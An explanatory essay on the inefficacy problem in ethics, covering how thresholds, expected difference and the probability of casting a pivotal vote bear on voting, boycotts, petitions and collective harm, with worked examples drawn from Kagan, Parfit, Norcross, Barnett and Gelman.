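# Threshold outcomes and whether one contributor makes an expected difference

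## Why does one contribution seem to make no difference?

Many outcomes depend on how many people take part. A candidate wins if enough people vote for her, a shop stops stocking a product if enough customers give it up, and a charity can relieve a famine if enough donors give. In nearly all such cases, the result would have been the same if any one participant had not taken part. Many acts together change the outcome, yet each act alone seems to change nothing. Philosophers call this puzzle the inefficacy problem, though some prefer "the problem of collective harm" or "collective impact". If each participant can truthfully think "it won't make a difference whether I do this", it is hard to explain why anyone should do it, even when the combined effect matters a great deal.

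### A committee of five

Suppose a town committee of five, including Ruth, votes on whether to repair a footbridge, and the repair needs three yes votes. Whether Ruth's vote changes the outcome depends only on how the other four vote.

| Others voting yes | Ways this can happen | If Ruth votes no | If Ruth votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no repair | no repair |
| 1 | 4 | no repair | no repair |
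| 2 | 6 | no repair | repair |
| 3 | 4 | repair | repair |
| 4 | 1 | repair | repair |

A threshold is the number of contributions at which the outcome changes, and here it is three. A contribution is pivotal if the total would have fallen short of the threshold without it. Ruth's yes is pivotal only when exactly two colleagues also vote yes. The actual difference her vote makes is the outcome with it minus what the outcome would have been without it, which is the whole repair when her vote is pivotal and nothing otherwise.

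The differences that individuals actually make do not necessarily add up to the difference they make together. If the committee votes 3–2 for the repair, each of the three yes votes is pivotal and makes the whole difference. If it votes 4–1, no single yes vote makes a difference, although the four together get the bridge repaired. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects dividing the credit equally, which would give each of the four yes voters a quarter of the bridge. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each person with five lives, and so would justify the superfluous fifth person in staying rather than leaving to save someone else who will otherwise die.

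Ruth has to vote before she knows what the others will do, so she cannot look up her actual difference. She can work out her expected difference, which is the average of the possible actual differences, with each one counting in proportion to its probability. Say the repair is worth $80,000 to the town after costs, and each colleague is as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the rest. Six of the 16 ways the others can vote make her pivotal, so:

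expected difference = (6/16 × $80,000) + (10/16 × $0) = $30,000

Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* describes the general method for calculating an act's expected value, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by the probability that the act will lead to it, then add up the products. The expected difference is the expected value of contributing minus that of not contributing. Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) gives the example of a gun with one loaded chamber out of several. Pointing it at someone and pulling the trigger will probably do no harm, but the expected difference is still negative.

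### An election, a boycott and a petition

With five voters, Ruth has a good chance of being pivotal. But if 20 million people vote and the better candidate wins by 300,000, she would still have won by 299,999 without any one of her supporters. Venkatesh says that a large-scale election decided by a single vote is unheard of, and Hedden concedes that only "tiny races for dog-catcher" come down to one vote.

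In a boycott, a person contributes by not buying something. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate each time 25 have sold. If customers buy 210 chickens in a week, the butcher orders eight crates. If one customer becomes vegetarian and sales drop to 209, the butcher still orders eight. One customer's decision not to buy a chicken cancels a crate only when sales would otherwise have been an exact multiple of 25, such as 200.

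Suppose a parliament must debate any petition that reaches 100,000 signatures. One signature makes no difference to the outcome of a petition that closes at 140,000 or at 60,000. If the petition closes at exactly 100,000, every signature was pivotal, because it would have failed without any one of them. The order of signing doesn't matter, though people tend to picture the last signer as the one who made the difference.

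### Self-interest and the good of everyone

Ruth's town has 2,000 residents who all use the bridge equally, so her share of the $80,000 is $40. Voting yes brings her an expected benefit of 6/16 × $40, or $15. If the meeting takes an evening she values at $20, she will stay home if she considers only her own interests, and the town will lose $30,000 in expectation. Whether voting benefits her is therefore a different question from whether someone who cares about everyone affected has reason to cast her vote.

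The free-rider problem concerns whether a person gains more from contributing than it costs her. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, broadly defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without helping to meet its cost. People can be tempted to free ride even when nobody doubts that a contribution does some good. For example, if a $100 gift produces $1,000 of benefit shared equally among 10,000 people, including the giver, the giver gets back ten cents.

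Economists and political scientists worked on this question first. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957, quoted by DBx 2017 on the blog Cafe Hayek), Anthony Downs observed that a single vote "is lost in a sea of other votes". He concluded that each voter has a motive to stay uninformed, because a voter who studies the issues does all the work of studying them and gets the same government regardless. The same reasoning applies to voting at all, since a tiny chance of deciding the election, multiplied by one voter's personal gain, will rarely outweigh the trouble of going to the polls. Mancur Olson generalised the point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Until then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view had been that policy is roughly the sum of the forces of all the interested groups. That view assumes that people with a shared interest will act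 on it, which Olson treated as something that needed explaining.

The moral version concerns people who are not trying to save themselves trouble. Jonathan Glover discussed it in a 1975 essay on the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". The essay later appeared in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. One of Glover's examples is a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because somebody else would do it anyway. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, adapted another of Glover's cases into Drops of Water, the best-known example in this literature. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, desperately thirsty. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will be driven out to the men so they can share the water equally. Each pint gives each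 man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice.

None of the altruists is thirsty, and none gains from the water the others give. Keeping one's pint is therefore not free riding, as Nefsky points out in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. Free riding can overlap with the moral problem of seeming to make no difference, as when someone sneaks onto the subway and reasons that three dollars will not affect the service. The moral problem is most awkward for consequentialists, who hold that an act is right or wrong because of the difference it makes. They want to condemn pollution and overfishing because of the results, but the results seem the same whatever any one person does. Nefsky argues that rival moral theories face the problem too, since most of them also tell people to help where they can, and it is unclear that one pint helps.

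### Three structures

The committee, the election and the petition each have a single sharp threshold. Contributions achieve nothing until they reach it, and any beyond it are surplus. Glover calls this an absolute threshold and concludes that a voter who knew how everyone else would vote would have no reason to turn out, side effects apart, unless that vote would make or break a tie. Kagan's fishing village also has a sharp threshold, but crossing it produces an outcome nobody wants. The lake's fish population can recover from the loss of a few extra fish, up to some unknown point at which catching one more makes it crash.

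The butcher's orders instead have many thresholds, spaced at intervals. Crossing one affects a crate of 25 chickens rather than the whole industry, but there are far more of them to cross. Real supply chains have several layers of thresholds. The butcher calls a supplier, who contacts the farm only after enough calls, and the farm may then expand by a thousand birds at once. Hedden uses the term "triggering case" for any case, with one threshold or many, in which there is at least one number *k* such that the outcome is worse if *k* or more people do the harmful thing than if fewer do.

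In Drops of Water, every pint adds to the water in the cart, but the change seems too small to matter to anyone. Glover's example is an electric heater left on during a power shortage, which might prolong everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. He calls the smallest difference people can detect a discrimination threshold, and he denies that harm below it counts as zero. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Uneasy about this, they return a week later, and each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. The villagers lose the same 10,000 beans and go just as hungry, yet no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, if a hundred such acts add up to one noticeable harm, each act did a hundredth of it. He does not extend the principle to elections, where he thinks a vote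 that fails to tip the result has no effect on it.

It matters a good deal whether a case has sharp thresholds or changes gradually. If there are one or more sharp thresholds, a contribution has a chance of making a large difference, and Parfit thinks it implausible to deny that a very small chance is a chance. He concedes that it is less implausible to deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit. Kagan finds it hard to take seriously the idea of a pain that gets worse without the sufferer being able to tell. Philosophers dispute whether gradual cases must contain a sharp change somewhere.

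### The inefficacy argument

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, states the reasoning behind "it won't make a difference" as an argument with two premises. In slightly plainer words:

1. If an outcome will occur whether or not you act in a certain way, you have no reason connected with that outcome to act in that way.
2. The outcome will occur whether or not you act in that way.
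3. Therefore you have no reason connected with that outcome to act in that way.

The conclusion rules out only reasons to vote that have to do with who wins. Someone who promised a friend to vote still has the promise as a reason.

Premise 2 is sometimes false for simple reasons. A donation that puts one child through school makes a difference, even though world poverty will continue whatever the donor does. Glover calls the mistake of looking at the wrong outcome a "size illusion", according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his essay. Sometimes premise 2 is true for reasons that have nothing to do with large numbers. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, varies Drops of Water by adding a reliable machine that will fill the cart to the top however much the altruists pour in, so it is no puzzle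 that their pints are useless. Glover's scientist is in a similar position because of pre-emption, which means that someone else would have made the contribution if this person had not. The inefficacy problem proper arises while the outcome is still open and depends on what people go on to do.

A few philosophers accept the conclusion. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that no individual has a climate-related reason to give up a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, and that people should work to change the law instead. Gunnemyr replies that the same reasoning would also justify staying out of politics, because Sweden's climate policy will most likely be the same whether or not Gunnemyr campaigns to change it.

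Most replies deny one of the premises. Those who deny premise 1 look for a reason to contribute that holds even if the outcome would be the same either way. Garrett Cullity argues that it is unfair to leave others to do what everyone ought to be doing. Christopher Kutz appeals to participation, since people who intentionally do their part in a joint project share in the authorship of what the group does. Nefsky objects that these reasons presuppose that the act helps, which is what is in doubt. Pouring in a pint counts as doing one's part in relieving thirst only if the pint helps, and if all that matters is showing solidarity, the altruists could hold up a banner and keep their water. Nefsky and Gunnemyr also deny premise 1, but they argue that an act can help to bring about an outcome without deciding it.

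Those who deny premise 2 argue that the individual act does, or might, make a difference. Parfit argues this about Drops of Water, insisting that relief can be real but too slight to notice. For cases with thresholds, the usual answer is the expected-value reply, on which a small chance of being pivotal matters in proportion to the size of the change it could bring. This reply challenges premise 2 somewhat indirectly, because after a landslide the premise turns out to have been true of every voter, though none could have been certain of it beforehand. The reply therefore works only if reasons depend on expected rather than actual differences. Gunnemyr calls this a subjective reason to vote, one that depends on the voter's limited knowledge, and thinks something is still missing, because a voter whose candidate was going to win anyway had no objective reason to vote. That may be so, but it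 doesn't help Ruth, who has to vote before she learns whether her colleagues' votes form one of the ten combinations, out of 16, in which hers changes nothing.

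## How can a small chance of being pivotal carry a proportional share of the value?

The best-known versions of the expected-value reply concern chickens. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that giving up meat lowers demand and makes factory farming less profitable, so farmers breed fewer animals. Critics answered that producers will not notice the loss of one customer among millions. Peter Wenz, for example, wrote that below certain thresholds a change in demand has "absolutely no effect on price, profit and production". In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), Singer conceded the point but noted that it also supports the case for vegetarianism. If losing one customer has no effect and losing millions has a large one, the industry must shrink at some points in between.

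Singer supposes, for illustration, that every 10,000 vegetarians mean one fewer poultry unit of 20,000 birds. One new vegetarian in 10,000 would then save 100,000 chickens a year, and the rest would save none. (These figures are consistent if a unit raises five flocks a year.) Someone who has no idea whether her decision will close a unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their likely effects on everyone's welfare, values that chance the same as saving ten birds for certain.

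Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, starts from 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year. Suppose the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 of them give up chicken, and then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year. The sum for one new vegetarian is:

1/10,000 × 250,000 chickens = 25 chickens a year

That is exactly what she used to eat. Norcross admits not knowing whether 10,000 is the right number but says it doesn't matter, because a bigger threshold means a smaller chance of a bigger cut. Norcross also argues against dismissing a 1 in 10,000 chance, pointing out that a plane is far less likely than that to need its oxygen masks in a given week, yet people would be outraged if an airline knowingly flew it without working masks.

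Norcross has a second argument, which doesn't depend on being pivotal. If vegetarianism is spreading, an extra convert makes the next threshold arrive sooner. Suppose 5,000 people convert each year, so that the industry makes a cut every two years. One more convert brings each cut forward by a five-thousandth of a year, a little under two hours. This spares 50 chickens every two years, or 25 a year, as before. The argument assumes that producers react as soon as the 10,000th convert arrives. If they review their output once a season, most cuts will come in the same season with or without her, so she again has a small chance of a large effect.

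### Kagan's butcher and Parfit's voter

Singer and Norcross had to invent their thresholds, but Kagan argues that a shopper can calculate the expected harm without knowing the threshold, provided the butcher is trying to keep up with demand. A butcher who ordered fewer chickens than he sold would run out, and if he ordered more, the surplus would rot. So if every *T*th sale triggers an order, the order must be for about *T* chickens. Each purchase then has roughly a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* chickens to suffer, which gives an expected total of about one chicken whether *T* is 25, 100 or 144. Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, writes this as (1/*N*) × *N* × *h* = *h*, where *N* is the threshold and *h* is the harm involved in producing one chicken.

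Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter. It stays green for most of the day, turns yellow when 24 chickens have sold, and flashes red at the 25th sale, when the butcher orders another crate. A customer who saw yellow would know that her purchase would condemn 25 more chickens. Real shops have no such light, so she knows only that she has a 1 in 25 chance of making the 25th purchase.

Kagan then corrects this picture, since whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not the customer's place in the queue. On a day when 67 chickens sell, the customer who buys the 50th makes the light flash red, but if she had walked past, the next customer would have done so. Kagan still puts the chance of making a difference at 1 in 25, arguing that a shopper with no special information must treat a total that is an exact multiple of 25 as just as likely as one that is 1, 2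 or 24 over.

Kagan's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the buyer has no special information about how many chickens will sell. He imagines a call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who can prove that exactly 66 other chickens will sell today. A 67th sale cannot trigger an order, so the expected harm of buying one is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist would then have no objection to the purchase, leaving aside its influence on other people.

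Parfit applied the same arithmetic to voting. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, answered two essays whose authors thought that a person trying to do the most good should ignore very tiny chances. He credited his answer to Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965), and repeated it in *Reasons and Persons*. He took the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election to be 1 in 100 million, on an estimate for a large marginal state, and there were then about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory is worth *b* to the average American, then:

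expected benefit of voting = (200 million × *b*) / 100 million = 2*b*

Voting therefore does more good than harm if *b* is more than half the cost of voting. If voting costs someone $20 in time and trouble, the better president would have to be worth more than $10 to the average American, and Parfit thought only a cynic could doubt that this would be true. The large number of people affected roughly cancels out the small chance of being pivotal. How closely it does so depends on the estimate of that chance, and Parfit warned against estimating it by treating every pattern of votes as equally likely.

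### Gibbard's sum

Allan Gibbard had already made a more general argument in a doctoral dissertation of 1971, which came out as a book in 1990, according to a University of Michigan list of his publications. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes the main passage. Gibbard's example is "gas cheats", people who put extra strain on a gas supply that depends on everyone's cooperation. Imagine adding them one at a time. The first cheat has some effect in a world with no others, the second has some effect in a world with one other, and so on. The effect of all of them together is the sum of these steps. With V(*n*) for the value of the outcome when *n* people cheat:

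V(*n*) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(*n*) − V(*n* − 1)]

The total effect of many acts of cheating equals the sum of the effects of each additional act, because the intermediate values cancel when the steps are added. If the total effect is a calamity, at least one of the steps must do harm, so an individual can do harm by cheating. Gibbard concludes that a utilitarian who is thinking of cheating should divide the likely effect of a large number of such acts by their number.

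Dividing the total harm by the number of people who cheat doesn't by itself give the expected difference each person makes. Someone's cheating is certain to trigger the harm, but whether a particular person's does depends on how many others cheat. Suppose 100 people cheat and the supply fails at the 60th, causing a loss of 1,000 units. The average loss is 10 units per cheater, but someone who knows that at least 80 others are cheating makes an expected difference of zero, because the supply will fail whether or not she joins them. The average is the right figure for her if, as far as she can tell, she is equally likely to be in any position from the first cheater to the 100th. Gibbard adds the condition that the system is likely to be under strain even if everyone cooperates.

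Budolfson attributes the same idea to Singer, Norcross and Kagan, that the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all acts like it. He objects that people often know too much about their situation for this to be true.

### The general formula

Averages are a shortcut, and it is safer to calculate the expected difference directly. Let V(*n*) now be the value of the outcome when *n* people contribute. Someone who joins *n* others changes it from V(*n*) to V(*n* + 1). She doesn't know *n*, so she multiplies each possible change by its probability and adds up the results, which is what the sign Σ means:

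expected difference = Σ P(*n* others contribute) × [V(*n* + 1) − V(*n*)]

The formula in this form assumes that her choice has no influence on theirs.

With a single threshold *T* and a benefit *B* for reaching it, V is zero below *T* and stays at *B* from there on. One more contribution then changes nothing unless exactly *T* − 1 others have contributed, and all but one of the terms vanish:

expected difference = P(*n* = *T* − 1) × *B*

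For Ruth on the footbridge committee, this is 6/16 × $80,000, the same $30,000 as before.

The uncertainty may also concern the threshold. In Kagan's fishing village, nobody knows how many extra fish the lake can lose before its stock crashes. Suppose a villager knows that 299 others will each take an extra fish, and thinks the crash is equally likely to come at any number from 1 to 300. There is a 1 in 300 chance that it comes at exactly 300, in which case her fish would trigger it. Her expected harm is therefore a three-hundredth of the damage from a crash, the same as the average harm per villager. But if a biologist has told the village that the limit is about 40, her fish almost certainly makes no difference, because the others will destroy the stock without her. Kagan's first, simplified formula gives each of *n* people a 1 in *n* chance of triggering the harm, which is correct in the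 first case but badly wrong in the second.

The general formula also works where there is no threshold. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, returns to the example of altruists filling a water cart. Until the cart is full, each pint adds the same amount, so V(*n* + 1) − V(*n*) is constant and the expected difference equals the average effect, however likely each *n* is. Once the cart is full, any further pint overflows. Parfit notes that in other cases each extra contribution may add a bit less than the one before, and that the two figures then differ. For example, if the first 100 donations to a shelter each do 10 units of good and the next 100 each do 4, the average over all 200 is 7. A donor who knows that between 100 and 199 others are giving will add only 4.

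### One petition, three signers

Suppose a petition needs 5,000 signatures, and its success is worth 10,000 units of value. A signature is pivotal if exactly 4,999 other people sign. Three people are deciding whether to sign petitions like this. Each has a different range in mind for how many others will sign, and thinks every number in that range is equally likely.

| Expected number of other signers | Possible numbers | Chance of exactly 4,999 | Expected difference |
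|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9,999 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 unit |
| 4,500 to 5,499 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 units |
| 0 to 3,999 | 4,000 | none | nothing |

The threshold and the benefit are the same in every row, so a signature's value comes from the probability that it brings the total exactly to the threshold, not from the mere existence of a threshold. If signing takes effort worth 3 units, only the person who expects between 4,500 and 5,499 others to sign has enough reason to do so.

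The value of an extra signature depends on how much it raises the petition's chance of success, not on how high that chance already is. In the first two rows, the petition has a 50% chance of succeeding without the extra signature. Adding it raises the chance to 50.01% in the first row and 50.1% in the second. Multiplying those increases by 10,000 units gives the 1 unit and the 10 units in the table. A signature is worth nothing in the third row because the petition is bound to fail. It would also be worth nothing to someone who expected between 6,000 and 9,999 other signatures, since the petition would then be bound to succeed.

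None of these signatures is worth a proportional share of the benefit. If 5,000 people sign and the petition just succeeds, an equal share is 10,000 / 5,000, or 2 units. The first signer's expected difference is half of that, and the second's is five times as much. A signer's expected difference would be 2 units if the chance that exactly 4,999 others sign were 1 in 5,000. So a small chance of being pivotal carries a proportional share of the value only when that chance is about one divided by the number of contributions needed, which a threshold alone does not guarantee.

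The butcher's customer needs much less ignorance for her expected effect to equal a proportional share, because she has many thresholds to hit. Suppose she thinks that between 180 and 204 other chickens will sell this week, with every number equally likely. Only 199 would make her purchase pivotal, so she has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, or one chicken in expectation. Kagan's answer therefore still holds when she knows the total to within a single crate, but not when she has better information. If she can narrow the range to between 195 and 204, her purchase causes 2.5 chickens to suffer in expectation, and if she knows the total is between 205 and 219, it causes none to suffer.

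### Expected difference and credit

If the petition closes at exactly 5,000 signatures, every signer is pivotal and makes an actual difference of 10,000 units. These differences add up to 50 million units, although the petition is worth only 10,000. If one more person signs just before it closes, the petition still succeeds, but nobody is pivotal and each signer's actual difference is zero.

This would be a ridiculous way to hand out credit. People divide credit afterwards, and the shares should add up to what the group achieved. The difference each signer makes, actual or expected, comes from a separate comparison, so the 5,000 differences need not add up to any particular total.

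Someone who uses shares to decide what to do may stay where she isn't needed or leave where she is. Kagan's superfluous fifth rescuer makes the first mistake, because her share looks large. In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, a hundred people will die unless four particular rescuers all take part, but one of the four could instead save fifty other people on her own. Her equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so if she went by shares she would leave, and fifty more people would die than if she had stayed. Parfit holds that each of the four saves all hundred, with the help of the others.

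Dividing a total is still a reasonable way to estimate an expected difference when nothing is known about where the thresholds lie. Nye describes how Avram Hiller does this for greenhouse gases, which can do harm at many thresholds, such as the height at which a storm surge tops a flood defence. A larger emission has a proportionally larger chance of crossing one of them, and nobody knows of any reason why one tonne would be more dangerous than another. Hiller therefore multiplies the total expected harm by the emission's fraction of the total. John Nolt had estimated that the lifetime emissions of an average American, 1,840 tonnes, kill or severely harm one or two people. Using the lower figure, Hiller puts the expected harm of a 40-kilometre Sunday drive, the kind Sinnott-Armstrong excused, at about five and a half hours of someone's life, or one ruined afternoon. This is an estimate of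 the harm the driver would probably prevent, on average, by staying at home, not of her share of the blame for climate change.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit thought that an extra principle was needed for cases like that of the 5,001 people whose signatures turned out to make no difference. On this principle, someone can be required to do an act that benefits nobody because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. He withdrew this in the 1988 draft, where he thought it enough to ask what each person should do given what she has reason to believe. He gave the example of miners who are trapped by rising water and are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first floodgate saves ten men if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine men wherever they are. Closing either of the first two saves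 five men in expectation, so the rescuers should close the third, although they can be certain that one of the others would have saved ten. Similarly, someone who signed the petition when she thought there might well be 4,999 others had a good reason to sign, even though there turned out to be 5,000. She would have had no such reason if she had known there would be 5,000 others.

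## How likely is one vote to decide an election?

Parfit's case for voting rested on an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Elections are the easiest threshold case in which to check such a figure, because everyone knows the threshold, pollsters ask people how they will vote, and officials publish the margins. Even so, estimates for an election of the same size have ranged from about 1 in 14,000 to less than 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹, both from the same model.

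### Voters as coin tosses

The binomial model represents each vote as the toss of a coin. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, calls the candidates Daisy and Donald. Suppose 2*m* other people vote, and each independently has probability *p* of choosing Daisy. One more vote breaks a tie if exactly *m* of them choose her, which has the probability:

P(tie) = C(2*m*, *m*) × *p*ᵐ × (1 − *p*)ᵐ

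Here C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of different ways to pick the *m* people who vote for Daisy.

If the coin is fair (*p* is 50%) and there are *n* other voters, the chance of a tie is close to √(2/(π*n*)). The approximation is decent even for Ruth's committee, where it gives 40% and the exact figure is 37.5%. With a million other voters, the chance is about 1 in 1,250. Quadrupling the number of voters only halves the chance, while the result affects four times as many people. On this version of the model, someone who cares about everyone has more reason to vote in a big country than in a small one.

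The philosopher Jason Brennan modeled each voter as a slightly biased coin and got the opposite result. In an example that Barnett quotes from Brennan's book *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), 122,293,322 people vote, as in the 2004 presidential election. Each has a 50.5% chance of choosing the better candidate, whose victory is worth $33 billion to the public. The chance of a tie is then below 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹, and the expected benefit of a vote is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰.

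Splitting the formula into two parts shows where this number comes from:

P(tie) = (chance of a tie with a fair coin) × [4*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ

With a fair coin, 4*p*(1 − *p*) is exactly 1, so the second part has no effect. With Brennan's coin it is 0.9999, and *m* is about 61 million. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself that many times gives almost zero. Barnett calculates that if Brennan had used a 50% coin and changed nothing else, one vote would have been worth more than $1 million.

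### A known coin and an unknown one

An answer that depends this much on half a percentage point is suspicious. It does so because the total from a large number of coin tosses is usually very close to its average. In Brennan's example, Daisy's average total is some 611,000 votes above half, and the standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is only about 5,500 votes. Donald therefore needs a result more than 100 standard deviations from the average. Barnett puts his chance of winning or tying at less than 8.84 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, which is about as unlikely as winning a one-in-a-million lottery 442 times in a row. Even with only 500,000 voters, Donald's chance in the model is less than one in a trillion, although he is just one point behind.

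Nobody should be that sure of a result because of a one-point lead. The model goes wrong by treating *p* as known. A poll that puts Daisy at 50.5% is evidence about her support, and her true support might well be 48% or 53%. (For someone who doesn't know *p*, the votes are also no longer independent, since each one is a clue to the others.)

Suppose a voter thinks that Daisy's share is equally likely to be anything from 48% to 53%. The middle of this range is still 50.5%. But the range covers about 6.1 million possible vote totals, all equally likely, and one of them is a tie. The chance of a tie is therefore about 1 in 6.1 million. More generally, if *f* is the height of the voter's probability curve at a 50% share, then:

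P(tie) ≈ *f* / *n*

In this example, the curve is flat and five percentage points wide, so its height is 1/0.05, or 20, and the chance is 20/*n*. The fair coin gives a very high chance because it puts nearly all the probability on results very close to a tie. Brennan's coin concentrates the probability half a percentage point away, leaving almost none at 50%.

### Two lower bounds

Voters rarely have a whole probability curve in mind, but they may have a view about how likely an upset is. Barnett shows that this is nearly enough. Let *N* be the number of voters, and let *u* be the chance of an upset, meaning that the leading candidate gets no more than half of everyone else's votes. Barnett makes two assumptions:

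- **Partial unimodality:** the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the votes as to get any particular smaller share.
- **Narrow upsets:** if the leading candidate fails to win a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent.

Suppose Daisy leads, a million other people are voting, and Donald has a 10% chance of an upset. By the narrow upsets assumption, there is at least a 5% chance that Daisy gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That band contains about 50,000 possible totals. By partial unimodality, an exact tie is at least as likely as any other total in the band, so it must have at least an average share of the 5%. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 5% divided by 50,000, or 1 in a million. With *d* for the chance that one vote makes or breaks a tie, the general result is:

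*d* ≥ (*u*/2) / (*N*/20) = 10*u*/*N*

One vote has at least a 5/*N* chance of deciding an even race. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, the vote has at least a 1/*N* chance of being decisive. Barnett supports the narrow upsets assumption with US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. The polling leader lost 12 of those races, and finished within ten points of the winner in all but one of the 12, Kansas in 2014.

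The philosopher Toby Ord has a similar proof that doesn't need the narrow upsets assumption. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses it in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. Ord assumes only that the probability curve for a candidate's share of the vote has a single peak. The peak cannot be on both sides of the 50% mark, so on at least one side the probabilities never fall as the share gets closer to 50%. That side contains *n*/2 possible totals and has a combined probability of at least *u*, since *u* is the smaller of the two candidates' chances. A tie is at least as likely as the average total on that side, so:

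*d* ≥ *u* / (*n*/2) = 2*u*/*n*

For an underdog with a 10% chance, this is 1/(5*n*), a fifth of Barnett's figure. Ord's bound is lower because it covers a very strange worst case, in which an underdog who wins is as likely to take 99% of the vote as 51%. The petition example had the same even spread. The signer thought every number of other signatures from 0 to 9,999 equally likely, so her chance of being pivotal was 1 in 10,000.

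The reasoning also works for other thresholds. If a motion needs two-thirds of the votes, the side without a peak may contain up to 2*n*/3 totals instead of *n*/2. The bound then falls to 1.5*u*/*n*, where *u* is the smaller of the motion's chances of passing and failing.

Both results are lower bounds, so the true chance can be much higher. Neither is very useful when *u* is tiny. If the underdog has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, Barnett's bound is only 1/(100*N*).

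### When is a vote worth its cost?

Barnett combines the bound with a condition on what is at stake. Let *B* be the total benefit to society if the better candidate wins, *b* the average benefit per citizen, and *c* the cost of voting. If the other votes are tied and a coin toss would decide the election, an extra vote for Daisy raises her chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If she is one vote behind, it raises her chance from zero to 50%. Either way the vote is worth half of *B*, so the expected benefit of voting is ½ × *B* × *d*.

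Since *B* is *b* × *N*, a chance of at least 1/*N* gives:

½ × *B* × *d* ≥ ½ × *bN* × 1/*N* = ½*b*

So voting is worthwhile if *b* is more than twice *c*, which Barnett calls the stakes condition. Parfit required *b* to be only half of *c*, because his estimate of the chance was equivalent to 2/*N* and he ignored the coin toss after a tie. With Ord's bound and a 10% chance of an upset, *b* has to be more than ten times *c*. If voting costs someone $20 in time and trouble, the better candidate must be worth more than $40 to the average citizen on Barnett's assumptions, or $200 on Ord's.

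All this assumes that every citizen votes. In reality, children and adults who don't vote benefit from better government without making a tie less likely, so the true requirement is lower.

Barnett thinks many elections easily meet the stakes condition. The US government collects about $10,000 a year per citizen in taxes, so a candidate who would spend it 5% more efficiently is worth $500 a year to the average citizen. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost more than $4,000 per citizen, but this counts towards *b* only if the other candidate would have decided differently. Barnett puts the expected benefit of a vote at no less than $134.92 in Brennan's own example, where the better candidate is worth about $270 per voter.

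If a chance of one in many millions should count at all, this refutes the claim that an expected-value calculation can never show that voting is worthwhile.

### Estimates from forecasts and past results

A lower bound applies to any election that meets its assumptions, but a detailed forecast gives a better estimate for a particular election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls from late October to estimate the chances of one vote deciding the 2008 presidential election.

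Americans elect a president through the electoral college, in which each state nearly always gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. One person's vote therefore decides the presidency only if their state is tied and its electoral votes settle the national result. Gelman and colleagues simulated 10,000 elections in which polling errors were correlated across states, so if the polls overstated Obama's support in one state, they tended to overstate it in others. For each state, they first calculated the share of simulations in which its electoral votes were needed for victory. They then used the spread of the state's results in those simulations to calculate the chance of an exact tie. They multiplied the two probabilities to get the chance that one vote would decide the election.

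A single vote's chance of deciding the election was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. Across the country, it averaged 1 in 60 million. Gelman and colleagues expected roughly 130 million people to vote, so the average was about twice Barnett's 1/*N* and very close to Parfit's 2/*N*.

The average hides large differences. In California, New York and Texas, the chance was closer to 1 in a billion. Gelman and colleagues concluded that people in such states need some other reason to vote, but that depends on the stakes. Take Barnett's $500 per citizen and a population of 300 million. The better candidate is then worth $150 billion, and a vote has the following expected benefit, allowing for the coin toss after a tie:

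| Chance of deciding the election | Expected benefit of a vote |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $7,500 |
| 1 in 60 million | $1,250 |
| 1 in a billion | $75 |

Even $75 would cover a short trip to the polls. The estimates for one-sided states are also much less reliable. Gelman and colleagues used a probability curve with thicker tails than the normal bell curve, to allow for unforeseen shocks. This choice hardly changed the estimated chance of a decisive vote in Ohio, a close state, but in the District of Columbia, which votes overwhelmingly Democratic, it raised the chance from 5 in 10⁸⁵ to 2 in a trillion. Polls are little help in choosing between those two figures, but even at the higher one, the vote would be worth only about 15 cents.

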